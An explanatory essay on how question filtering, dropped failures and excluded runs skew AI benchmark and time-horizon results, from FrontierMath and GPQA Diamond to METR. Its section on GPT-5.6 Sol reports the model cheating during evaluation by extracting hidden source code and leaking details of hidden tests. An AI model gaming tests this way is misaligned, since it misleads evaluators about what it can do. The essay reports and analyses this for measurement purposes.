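| AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 (48%) | 56.1% | 31 of 41 (75.6%) |

The middle column shows the largest rise that removing seven problems could have caused, assuming the system had failed all seven. The actual rises are between 28 and 38 points, and removal explains at most 6 to 8 points of each. The rest must come from the repaired problems or from differences between the test runs.

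Digital Applied attributes most of GPT-5.5's rise to the correction. That is plausible, because the removal of problems and about six extra successes on the 12 repaired ones would explain more than half of it. The correction could explain the whole rise, from 17 to 29, only if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before the repair and solved all 12 afterwards. This seems unlikely, because in that case it had solved only 17 of the other 29 problems. For GPT-5.5 Pro, even 12 extra successes would bring the total to only 31, one fewer than it achieved. Some of the gains therefore probably came from chance or from different settings, such as how long the models could reason.

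GPT-5.5's corrected score of 72.5% also seems to leave out one problem. No whole number of solved problems out of 41 gives that percentage, but 29 out of 40 does. If the missing problem counts as a failure, the score is 70.7%.

### Why 48% and 97.6% are not directly comparable

The co-mathematician's 48% was the highest score on the original Tier 4 in May 2026, though Tech Jacks Solutions notes that Google DeepMind itself made this claim. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September. That is almost 50 points higher, but the co-mathematician's own score rose by 28 points between the two versions. On the corrected set, Astra scored 22 points higher than the co-mathematician.

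This only roughly separates progress from correction, because the co-mathematician's two results may come from different runs. Scores on the corrected set alone are easier to compare. On the same 41 problems, the best score rose from 88% (36 solved) in June, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to 97.6% (40 solved) in September.

If the seven removed problems counted as failures, Astra's score would fall from 97.6% to 83% (40 out of 48). With the two public problems included, it would be 84% (42 out of 50) if Astra solved both. Epoch AI's figures imply that the seven were defective, in which case they should not count as failures and 97.6% is the right rate. If some of the seven were sound questions that nobody could answer, 97.6% may be too high, by 14 points at most.

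QbitAI also reports that Astra later solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

### A benchmark of open problems

Epoch AI's newer benchmark consists of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about Erdős's problems, selected them from 652 that were still open in August 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones and set no upper limit on difficulty. Each solution, if found by a person, had to merit a paper in a high-level journal.

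Because nobody knew the answers, the grader checks proofs. The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A separate program confirms that the proof addresses exactly the stated conjecture, uses only Lean's standard axioms and is valid at every step. A false conjecture is still a fair task because the model can disprove it, but a few conjectures might be impossible to prove or disprove from those axioms.

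The grader cannot check whether the Lean version of a conjecture means the same as the original. Fifty of the 68 Lean versions came from an existing public library. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that errors may remain and says the organisation is looking for more expert reviewers.

Requiring a Lean proof can also make scores understate mathematical ability. When an OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem, the ordinary proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of that length came from a known result that was not yet in Lean's library.

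The 68 conjectures also overlap. One problem is to find how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. Proving one of them would settle all three and add more than 4 points to a score.

### What the fixed budget adds

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. In the official run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

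Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, one that Erdős had called "perhaps my first serious problem". Epoch AI had measured its spending at another model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. At the real prices the solution cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. A budget set in advance makes this decision straightforward, even when it means leaving out an impressive result. (The correction is imperfect, because Astra had paced its work by a display that showed more money left than it really had.)

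Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 conjectures at least once. It solved two of these every time it tried, one in two of four attempts, and the other two in one of three attempts each. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of the conjectures it never solved.

Counting only successful attempts can greatly understate the cost of a solution. The cheapest successful attempts at the five conjectures cost $1,586 in total, or about $317 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or $44,000 per solution, which is over 100 times as much. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each of its two solutions, so the solutions gained from the extra spending were much more expensive.

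Keeping the denominator fixed will become harder as people publish solutions that later models may see in training. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving out any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest.

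If all 17 are left out, the other 51 problems are probably harder on average, and Astra scored zero on them in the official run. A new model's 3% on those 51 would therefore be a better result than Astra's 3% on the full set. Epoch AI's separate collection of open problems from various fields avoids such comparisons. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI retires each of these problems once somebody solves it and publishes no percentages.

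### Results published without a denominator

Many of the 17 solutions came from a single OpenAI release in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the release contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Calculating the model's success rate also requires the number of problems it tried. If each manuscript contained a solution to one problem, the rate would be 72% if the model tried 1,000 problems and 7% if it tried 10,000.

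The mathematician Terence Tao raised this issue in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, before OpenAI's release. Adamczewski and Bloom quote him as saying that "Successes are announced and failures are not." They call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator" and add that developers often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help. Epoch AI also complained in September that AI companies had disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive mathematical results.

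A proof's validity doesn't depend on how many other attempts failed, so leaving out failures doesn't weaken any individual result. But the failures matter to a mathematician who wants to know whether the same model is likely to solve the next problem and what the attempt might cost.

Bloom's list gives a partial denominator for OpenAI's release, because he chose the 68 conjectures before OpenAI published its results. The release contains solutions to at most 17 of them, or 25%. This figure is not comparable with Astra's 3%, because the budgets may have been very different and OpenAI may have concentrated on some of the conjectures and never tried others.

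A known denominator is also of limited use if the problems vary widely in difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran an AI agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in the Lean library. It solved nine, or 2.5%. This rate is close to Astra's 3%, but the two are hard to compare because the 353 statements included variants and separate parts of the same problems, and nobody had selected them for difficulty. The nine successes covered seven problems, only four of which were clearly solved. Bloom adds that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to known methods.

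## Tests built from questions that people solved or models failed

A solvability filter can raise people's scores as well as those of AI systems. Many evaluators compare an AI system with a human baseline, the success rate of people on the same tasks. If the test's designers also used those people's answers to choose which tasks to keep, the baseline is too high. Other designers keep only questions that AI models failed.

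### How the experts on GPQA Diamond reached 81%

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. Experts wrote the questions, each with four possible answers. Two other experts in the same field then tried each question, as did several skilled people from outside the field, who could search the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the experts answered 65% of questions correctly and the non-experts 34%, with the non-experts spending over half an hour per question on average. These rates cover all the submitted questions, before any filtering.

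AI developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both experts answered it correctly and most of the non-experts got it wrong. It could also qualify if only one expert was right, provided the other had made a clear mistake. Agreement between experts is evidence that the answer key is correct, and failure by the non-experts suggests that answering the question requires expertise, even with a search engine.

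Under this rule, the experts can't score below 50% on the subset, because a question qualifies only if at least one of them answered it correctly. LabIndex, a website that catalogues benchmarks, gives their accuracy on GPQA Diamond as 81.3%. This is consistent with the rule if both experts were right on 124 questions and one was right on the other 74, for a total of 322 correct answers out of 396. Selection therefore raised the experts' score by about 16 points.

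OpenAI later recruited experts with PhDs to answer the same questions, according to its *Learning to reason with LLMs*. They scored just under 70%, according to a press report quoted on the website Human Progress, which is about 12 points lower than the original experts' score.

New testers score lower because the questions were not chosen from those they happened to get right. Suppose there are 100 equally hard questions and every expert has a 65% chance of answering each correctly. Two experts will both be right on about 42 of them. Their score on those 42 is 100%, but a third expert would still score about 65%, because the 42 questions are no easier than the rest. New testers therefore give a fair expert score for the 198 questions. That score may still be too high for all the questions the writers submitted, because real questions differ in difficulty and those that two experts solved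 are probably easier than average. OpenAI's experts may also have been less specialised or less motivated than the original ones, which could explain some of the 12-point difference.

Whether OpenAI's o1 model beat the experts depends on which group of experts it is compared with. It scored 78%, which is 8 points above OpenAI's new group and 3 points below the original group. OpenAI announced that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on this benchmark, and the new group was the right one to compare it with.

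Some later publications seem to have mixed up the two groups of experts. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, the Inspect Evals page for the benchmark, gives 69.7% as the expert baseline "from the paper". *FrontierScience*, an OpenAI benchmark paper, also attributes a 70% baseline to Rein and colleagues. Both figures match the result of OpenAI's own experts. The distinction no longer affects whether the best models outscore the experts, since Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45% on 1 September 2026.

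### Human testing for ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. About a third of the tasks the designers tried out had more than one new grid to solve.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes test sessions with 407 members of the public, who succeeded in 62% of their 13,405 attempts at 1,848 grids. A task was kept only if at least two people had solved one or more of its grids within their first two tries. Two other testers later completed every task in the evaluation sets.

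At least two people had solved each task that remained after selection, but the success rate on these tasks was still 66% over all attempts, or 75% averaged by task. Selection raised the rate over all attempts by only about 4 points, although the designers also removed tasks for other reasons, such as being too similar to another puzzle. The effect is smaller than on GPQA Diamond partly because the selection rule is looser. A task needed only two successes from up to ten testers.

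The best AI systems scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. That was 97 points below the share of tasks that at least one person could solve, which was 100%, but about 63 points below the success rate of ordinary human attempts.

For the original ARC-AGI, the designers had results on the private tasks from only two people, who scored 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (2024) later tested over 1,700 people on all 800 public tasks, with an average of 10 to 12 people per task. Its human success rates don't have this selection problem because it covered every public task, including any that people failed.

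### What "100%" means on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with short games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the goal as well as how to reach it. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), "humans can solve 100% of the environments", while leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. (Newer models have since scored far higher.)

A game could enter the test only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level without having seen the game before. In total, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, and 135 of the games entered the test. Some of the other 279 also met this requirement, but the paper's figure of 100% for humans would be the same if none had. That figure follows from the selection rule and does not mean that any one person can complete every game.

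A game can pass this rule even if most people fail the game. Suppose each of the ten people has a 30% chance of success. The probability that nobody succeeds is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, and the probability that exactly one person succeeds is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or 12.1%, so the probability that at least two succeed is 85%. The table gives this probability for other chances of success, along with the average success rate that the ten testers would have on the games that pass.

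| Each person's chance of success | Probability that the game passes | Testers' average success rate on games that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 23% |
| 20% | 62% | 28% |
| 30% | 85% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% |

New testers would succeed at the rate in the first column. For a game that 10% of people can complete, the original testers' success rate would be more than twice the true rate. The bias almost disappears for games that half of all people can complete. Many of the actual games had at least six successful players, so the bias for those games is probably small.

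The designers sent games that failed the rule back to their developers. They watched recordings of the players to see where people got stuck, and often found unclear mechanics or sudden jumps in difficulty. Fixing unclear mechanics repairs the game, like Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath, but removing a jump in difficulty makes the test easier. Retesting also gives a game another chance to pass by luck. If each person has a 10% chance of solving a game, it passes 26% of the time in one round and 46% of the time within two, even if the developers change nothing.

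The designers also excluded some players. People earned $5 for each game they completed, and a few rushed through, abandoning hard games to look for easier ones. Leaving these sessions out is reasonable if the players weren't really trying. But people also give up because a game is too hard for them, and excluding those people would raise the human success rate.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring makes the comparison with AI harder still, because an AI system's score depends on how efficiently it plays. For each level, the designers divide a human number of actions by the AI system's number and square the result, so an AI system that needs 100 actions where the human figure is 10 scores 1%. The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level, and those who failed it don't count. (Human completion times can have the same problem.)

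If four out of ten people complete a level, the finisher with the third-fewest actions sets the standard. Scored against that standard, the six who failed would get zero and the least efficient finisher would get under 100%. The ten people would average less than 50%, even with the small bonus the formula allows for beating the standard. A score of 100% therefore represents the performance of a typical successful player, who on a hard level does much better than a typical person.

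The human tests are still useful. A game that two people independently complete is clearly not defective, so an AI system's failure on it is evidence about the system. The designers wanted tasks that people can do and AI can't, and for that they only need to know that some people succeed.

### Humanity's Last Exam and the reverse filter

By early 2025, leading models scored over 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, which left little room to measure further progress. In response, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of questions that the models of the time could not answer. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions on subjects from quantum mechanics to classical ballet. An early version had 3,000 questions, and the current one has 2,500.

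Before experts could submit a question, an automatic check gave it to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also to o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass with one correct answer, because that model might have guessed. From more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed and went on to human reviewers.

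At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say that these low scores are "partially by design". The check had already thrown out questions that o1 and the other models got right, so o1's score does not mean that it could answer only 8% of expert-level academic questions.

o1 did better on these questions than it had in the check, when it failed nearly all of them. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one when luck contributed to the first. A model's answers vary from run to run, so o1 failed some questions in the check that it could often answer.

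Suppose a model has no chance on 50 questions and a 40% chance on each of 50 others, so its expected score is 20%. In the check, it answers 20 correctly, and the designers drop those. The remaining 80 are the 50 it can't do and 30 on which it has a 40% chance. It scored 0% on these 80 in the check, but on a second run it will answer about 12 of them, or 15%. That rise is regression to the mean. The model's expected score stays below the original 20% because the remaining questions are, on average, harder for it.

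Suppose a second model also averages 20%, but its strengths are unrelated to the first model's. Its expected score on the 80 remaining questions is still 20%. It leads the first model by 5 points, although the two are equally good, because the filter removed questions that suited the first model. Real models often have similar strengths, so filtering usually makes a test harder for all of them, but hardest for the models used to filter it.

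The launch results are consistent with this pattern but don't prove it. On the questions without images, o1 scored 7.8%, while DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which the designers had not used in the check, scored 8.5% and 13.4%. But much of o3-mini's lead came from mathematics, where it scored 18.6% against o1's 7.4%, and o1 scored higher in the humanities. The designers had not used Grok 2 in the check either, yet it scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

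The filter can also make early progress look faster than it was. A new model no better than o1, but with different weaknesses, would probably have scored higher than o1 on this exam.

### Why the reverse filter collects wrong answers

A question with a wrong answer key is very likely to survive a filter that keeps only the questions models fail. If a model gives the right answer, the grader marks it wrong and the question stays. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. If the models correctly answer 800 of the 950 sound questions, the filter leaves 150 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 25%, and human reviewers then have to find them.

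Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The team later audited samples, removed or revised questions, and estimated that experts disagree with the answer to 15.4% of the public questions. Researchers at FutureHouse had claimed that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. In a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the estimated disagreement rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count as disagreement.

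*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a similar rate in physics. Of 99 closely reviewed questions that require several steps of reasoning, 16 had answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. If about 15% of the exam's answers are wrong, a model that always gives the right answer would score about 85%.

Removing these questions after seeing a model's results again raises the problem of one-sided audits. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded answers to six physics benchmarks. All six contained flaws, and the benchmarks substantially understated what leading models could do. On the corrected subsets, GPT-5.6 Sol solved over 90% of the problems at least once in four attempts. In many cases, the model had reached a correct solution where the reference solution was wrong. The researchers cite these cases as a sign that they did not simply exclude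 questions the model had failed.

### Experiments with adversarial selection

Adversarial selection means choosing questions because a particular model fails them. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured its effects on four existing language tests. They used each of 18 models in turn as the filter, training many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the text and removing the examples that these classifiers usually got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining examples.

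Filtering with stronger models generally produced tests that were harder for all the models tested. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Filtering also changed the models' ranking. Nearly every model lost several places when Phang and colleagues tested it on the set it had filtered, and none gained any. The order of the other models also changed depending on which model did the filtering. Some of these changes may be noise, because scores on the hardest sets were so close that a few answers could move a model several places.

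Five people had labelled each example in two of the tests, and they agreed less often about the examples that remained after strong filtering. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. A score on such a set may therefore depend heavily on questions whose official answer is doubtful.

Phang and colleagues found similar effects in tests for which people had written new questions to fool a model, which is closer to how Humanity's Last Exam was made. In two rounds of one such test, ANLI, the questions were written to fool a model called RoBERTa-Large, which scored well below chance on them. But they had only a few tests of this type and drew no firm conclusions from them.

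These experiments used one filtering model at a time, and the models were small by today's standards. Humanity's Last Exam used four to six filtering models, which should spread the penalty over more models. Using several would not remove the tendency to select disputed questions, which Phang and colleagues found with every strong filter. They advise against judging the difficulty of a filtered test by the scores of the models that filtered it. Four of the eight models in the exam's launch results had been used to filter its questions.

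### The gap between people and AI

All of these filters can make people look better compared with AI than they would on the original questions, but in different ways.

| Test | Effect on people's scores | Effect on AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Raises the original experts' score and lowers the non-experts' | Unclear, because experts had to succeed and non-experts had to fail |
| ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | Raises the original testers' score | Probably raises it if AI finds the same tasks hard |
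| Humanity's Last Exam | Supplies no comparable human score | Lowers it, most of all for the models in the filter |

GPQA Diamond also shows that the direction of the bias depends on which people a model is compared with. Its selection rule raises experts' scores and lowers non-experts' scores, so it can exaggerate a model's lead over a clever non-expert with a search engine and hide its lead over an expert.

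"Humanity's Last Exam" describes a significant gap between models and "the expert human frontier". It scores models on questions chosen because models failed them, while the human frontier is the combined knowledge of about 1,000 specialists who each wrote questions they could already answer. A specialist who sat the whole exam would probably fail most of the questions outside their own field.

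## Time horizons: failed human attempts and discarded AI runs

METR, whose engineers timed some of the SWE-bench tasks, compares AI with people by time instead of accuracy. It measures how long a task an AI system can complete, based on the time people need to do it. It leaves people's failed attempts out of those times but counts all of the AI system's failures. For one recent model, METR also considered discarding runs in which the model had cheated, which would have raised the result from about 11 hours to 71.

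### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the time people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

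METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For two times, this is the square root of their product, so 2 hours and 8 hours give 4 hours. The agent then attempts each task several times, eight in the original study and six now, and a program grades every run.

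Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones. If t is the length of a task, h the agent's time horizon and β a number for how steeply success falls with length, the agent's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

On a task as long as the horizon, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1, the chance is 67% on tasks half that long and 33% on tasks twice that long. Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

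The formula depends only on the ratio of t to h, so if METR's task lengths were all half what they should be, every horizon would be halved too.

### People who gave up

On the longer tasks, people made 558 attempts and succeeded in 286. An appendix to the same paper puts the number of attempts at about 460, so between 38% and 49% of them produced no usable time, depending on which total is correct. On the tasks that take seconds, only 13 of 249 attempts failed.

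Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for using only the successful human attempts. They would have needed many more attempts to estimate how people's chance of success grows with the time they spend. Many people also seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to AI systems, such as boredom or an interruption. The pay made this worse, because contractors could often earn more by guessing or giving up early and moving on to another task.

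Ignoring failed attempts doesn't distort the estimate of a task's length if the people who gave up would have taken about as long as those who finished. But suppose four people attempt a task and two finish, in 2 and 8 hours, while the other two give up but would have needed 16 hours each. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the successful times only, which is 4 hours, whereas the geometric mean of all four times is 8. An agent that solves half of such tasks would get a horizon of 4 hours instead of 8.

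Timing only the people who succeed makes hard tasks look shorter and lowers the measured time horizon. Kwa and colleagues reach the same conclusion and expect the largest error on long tasks, where people often succeed less than half the time. An error that grows with task length also makes the horizon appear to grow more slowly. If the true horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in 21 months, it doubles every 7 months. If METR estimates the length of 1-hour tasks correctly but puts 8-hour tasks at 4 hours, the horizon appears to double every 10.5 months.

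Survival analysis, a family of statistical methods for estimating the time until an event when some observations end before it happens, could make use of the failed attempts. It would treat an attempt abandoned after five hours as evidence that the person needed more than five. The standard methods assume that people who stop are no slower than those still working at that point, so they would still underestimate task lengths if mostly struggling people gave up.

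Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the contractors, counting their failures as they would for an AI system. They expected about 8 hours, the longest time they paid for on one task, but got about 1.5 hours. This is shorter than o3's horizon, though they think the pay scheme made it artificially low and warn against comparing it directly with a model's. Still, the result helps explain what task lengths mean. An "eight-hour task" took about eight hours for the people who completed it, but many others may have failed it. An AI system with an eight-hour horizon may therefore succeed on such tasks more often than METR's contractors did.

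Another error has the opposite effect, because METR's contractors don't know the projects they work on. On a few real faults in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintain it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results, warns that its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would take in an ordinary job. The horizon may therefore be too short for comparing AI with skilled outsiders and too long for comparing it with experienced employees.

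### Tasks without a measured human time

METR can keep a task even if none of its contractors succeeded at it. In the original study, 21 tasks had no valid human time, so the researchers estimated their lengths from less formal test runs and from similar tasks. They still required that at least one person, often a staff member, had completed each task. This requirement filters for solvability, but less strictly than requiring a contractor to succeed under test conditions.

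Dropping the tasks that no contractor finished could have raised the horizon. Suppose an agent solves three of ten eight-hour tasks, so its horizon is under eight hours. If no contractor finished four of the tasks the agent failed, dropping those four would leave it with three successes out of six and a horizon of about eight hours. The effect on METR's real results would probably be smaller, because the curve also depends on tasks of other lengths. Keeping the tasks avoids this bias, but the horizon then depends on how accurate the time estimates are.

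METR dropped 5 of the 71 very short tasks because more than one person had failed them. Each task should have taken only seconds, and only three or four people tried it, so if two of them failed, the task was probably unclear. Dropping these tasks therefore looks more like a correction than a bias. It also matters only for early models such as GPT-2, whose time horizon was two seconds.

Estimated lengths have become more important as models have improved. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) describes a larger collection of 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, compared with 6 of the earlier 14. The horizon of a model that can complete eight-hour tasks therefore depends mainly on tasks with estimated lengths.

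There is little evidence on how accurate such estimates are. In METR's small trial on SWE-bench, the shortest tasks took much longer than estimated, while two tasks estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours. These results are of little use for judging estimates for tasks of eight hours or more.

For the new collection, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. It generally removed or changed tasks that had confusing instructions or a grader that was wrong or easy for an agent to trick, so most of the removals were corrections. But the new mix of tasks changed the results even for models METR had already tested. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The measured doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

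METR thinks that the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and says this is a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid selection rule. It considers the new collection better overall. (In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the January figures are no longer its current ones.)

### How much errors in task length matter

Forecasts change much less if all task lengths are off by the same factor than if that factor grows with task length. Kwa and colleagues calculate when AI systems would reach a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, starting from the 39 minutes of OpenAI's o1. If all horizons were half as long as estimated, the date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long as estimated, it would be 4.8 years later. They also repeated their analysis with only the best or only the worst human time for each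 task and found the results largely unchanged. That tests whether the choice among successful times matters, but it still leaves out failed attempts.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, criticise METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. They recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without that assumption. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

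In the flat region, a small change in an agent's success rate can change its time horizon a lot, so leaving out a few tasks it failed could have a large effect. But the best current models have horizons of hours, where difficulty rises more regularly with task length.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same basic agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, its trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

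METR normally counts runs with cheating as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways. The table's second column shows how each method would affect a hypothetical task with one honest success, one honest failure and four runs with cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Success rate on the hypothetical task | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
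| Count as failures | 17% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 83% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated makes the time horizon six times as long as under METR's usual rule. It also removes a task entirely if Sol cheated in every run of it. Several of the most informative long tasks were lost this way, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

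The 11.3 and 270 hours are in effect worst-case bounds on the time horizon Sol would have had if it had worked honestly. Discarding the runs means assuming that, if Sol had worked honestly in them, they would have gone about as well as honest runs on similar tasks.

That assumption is hard to defend, because a model may cheat when its honest attempts are failing. In that case, 11.3 hours is closer to the truth. But a model may also take a shortcut on a task it could have solved, which would make 11.3 hours too low. The figure could also be too high, because any cheating that METR's reviewers missed counts as success. METR adds that a model's tendency to cheat may depend on the prompt and the exact wording of the task.

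METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The result depends too heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating, and discarding the runs leaves too little data on long tasks. The two higher figures are also far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable. The longest tasks in the original collection took about 30 hours, so a horizon of 71 or 270 hours comes from extending the fitted curve well past them, where a few different results can change the estimate substantially.

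The choice could also change how Sol ranks against other models. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 71 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but it based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

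Fixing the faults in the test environment and repeating every affected run would give a better estimate than any of the three treatments, provided that every new result counted, whether Sol succeeded or failed.

### The fastest team's time on a hacking task

Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to hacking. He found that the time horizon had doubled about every five months, reaching 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025. METR's figure for software tasks was then about an hour.

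The human times may explain part of this tenfold difference. Peters did the study as a hobby project and could not pay people to attempt the tasks. He had real times only for Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions, and most of these were "first blood" times, which record when the first team submitted a correct answer. He then estimated the lengths of other competition tasks with help from a language model, using the Cybench times as reference points.

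The first team to solve a task is usually much faster than a typical team. Suppose a typical team needs ten hours for a task, but one team in a hundred can solve it in under two. If 100 teams compete, there is a 63% chance that at least one finishes in under two hours. With 500 teams, the chance is over 99%. The same task would therefore tend to get a shorter length in a larger competition, although it is no easier.

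METR's method also ignores people who fail, but it averages the times of all those who succeed. Using only the fastest time shortens the estimated task lengths further, which lowers the horizon. A reader of Peters's study pointed out that first-blood times are not comparable with other human times. Peters agreed and said this could be a significant reason his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

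First-blood times can be wrong in other ways. Several members of a team may work on a task together, so two hours on the clock may represent eight hours of work. A team may also solve other tasks first, in which case the clock includes the time spent on those. If no team solves a task, it has no first-blood time, so evaluators have to estimate its length or leave it out.

Peters's test conditions probably lowered the horizon too. Each model had one attempt per task and could use its tools only 15 or 25 times on the competition tasks. He also found that some tasks in existing benchmarks were impossible to solve, and any that stayed in the count would have made the models look weaker. But some models had probably seen solutions in their training data, which would have made them look stronger.

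In November 2025, Peters announced plans for a larger study with several runs per task and human times from a paid security expert, checked against first-blood times where possible. Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, published a study of this kind in 2026, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes its time horizons of 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024.

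The horizon rose 31-fold, from 6 minutes to 3.1 hours, between models released about ten months apart. At Peters's rate of one doubling every five months, it would have grown only fourfold, to about 24 minutes. Most of the difference between the two studies must therefore come from the new tasks, human times and test conditions, or from unusually fast progress.

### Repeating only the failed runs

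The results from Lyptus Research also depend on how many tokens (short pieces of text) the models could process. GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of 2 million tokens per attempt, and 10.5 hours with a limit of 10 million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

It is unclear whether Lyptus Research repeated all the runs with the larger limit or only the failed ones. A third-party summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, describes the 10.5 hours as the result of "re-running GPT-5.3 Codex failures", while The Decoder mentions only the larger limit. If the summary is right, the horizon could only go up, because no success could become a failure.

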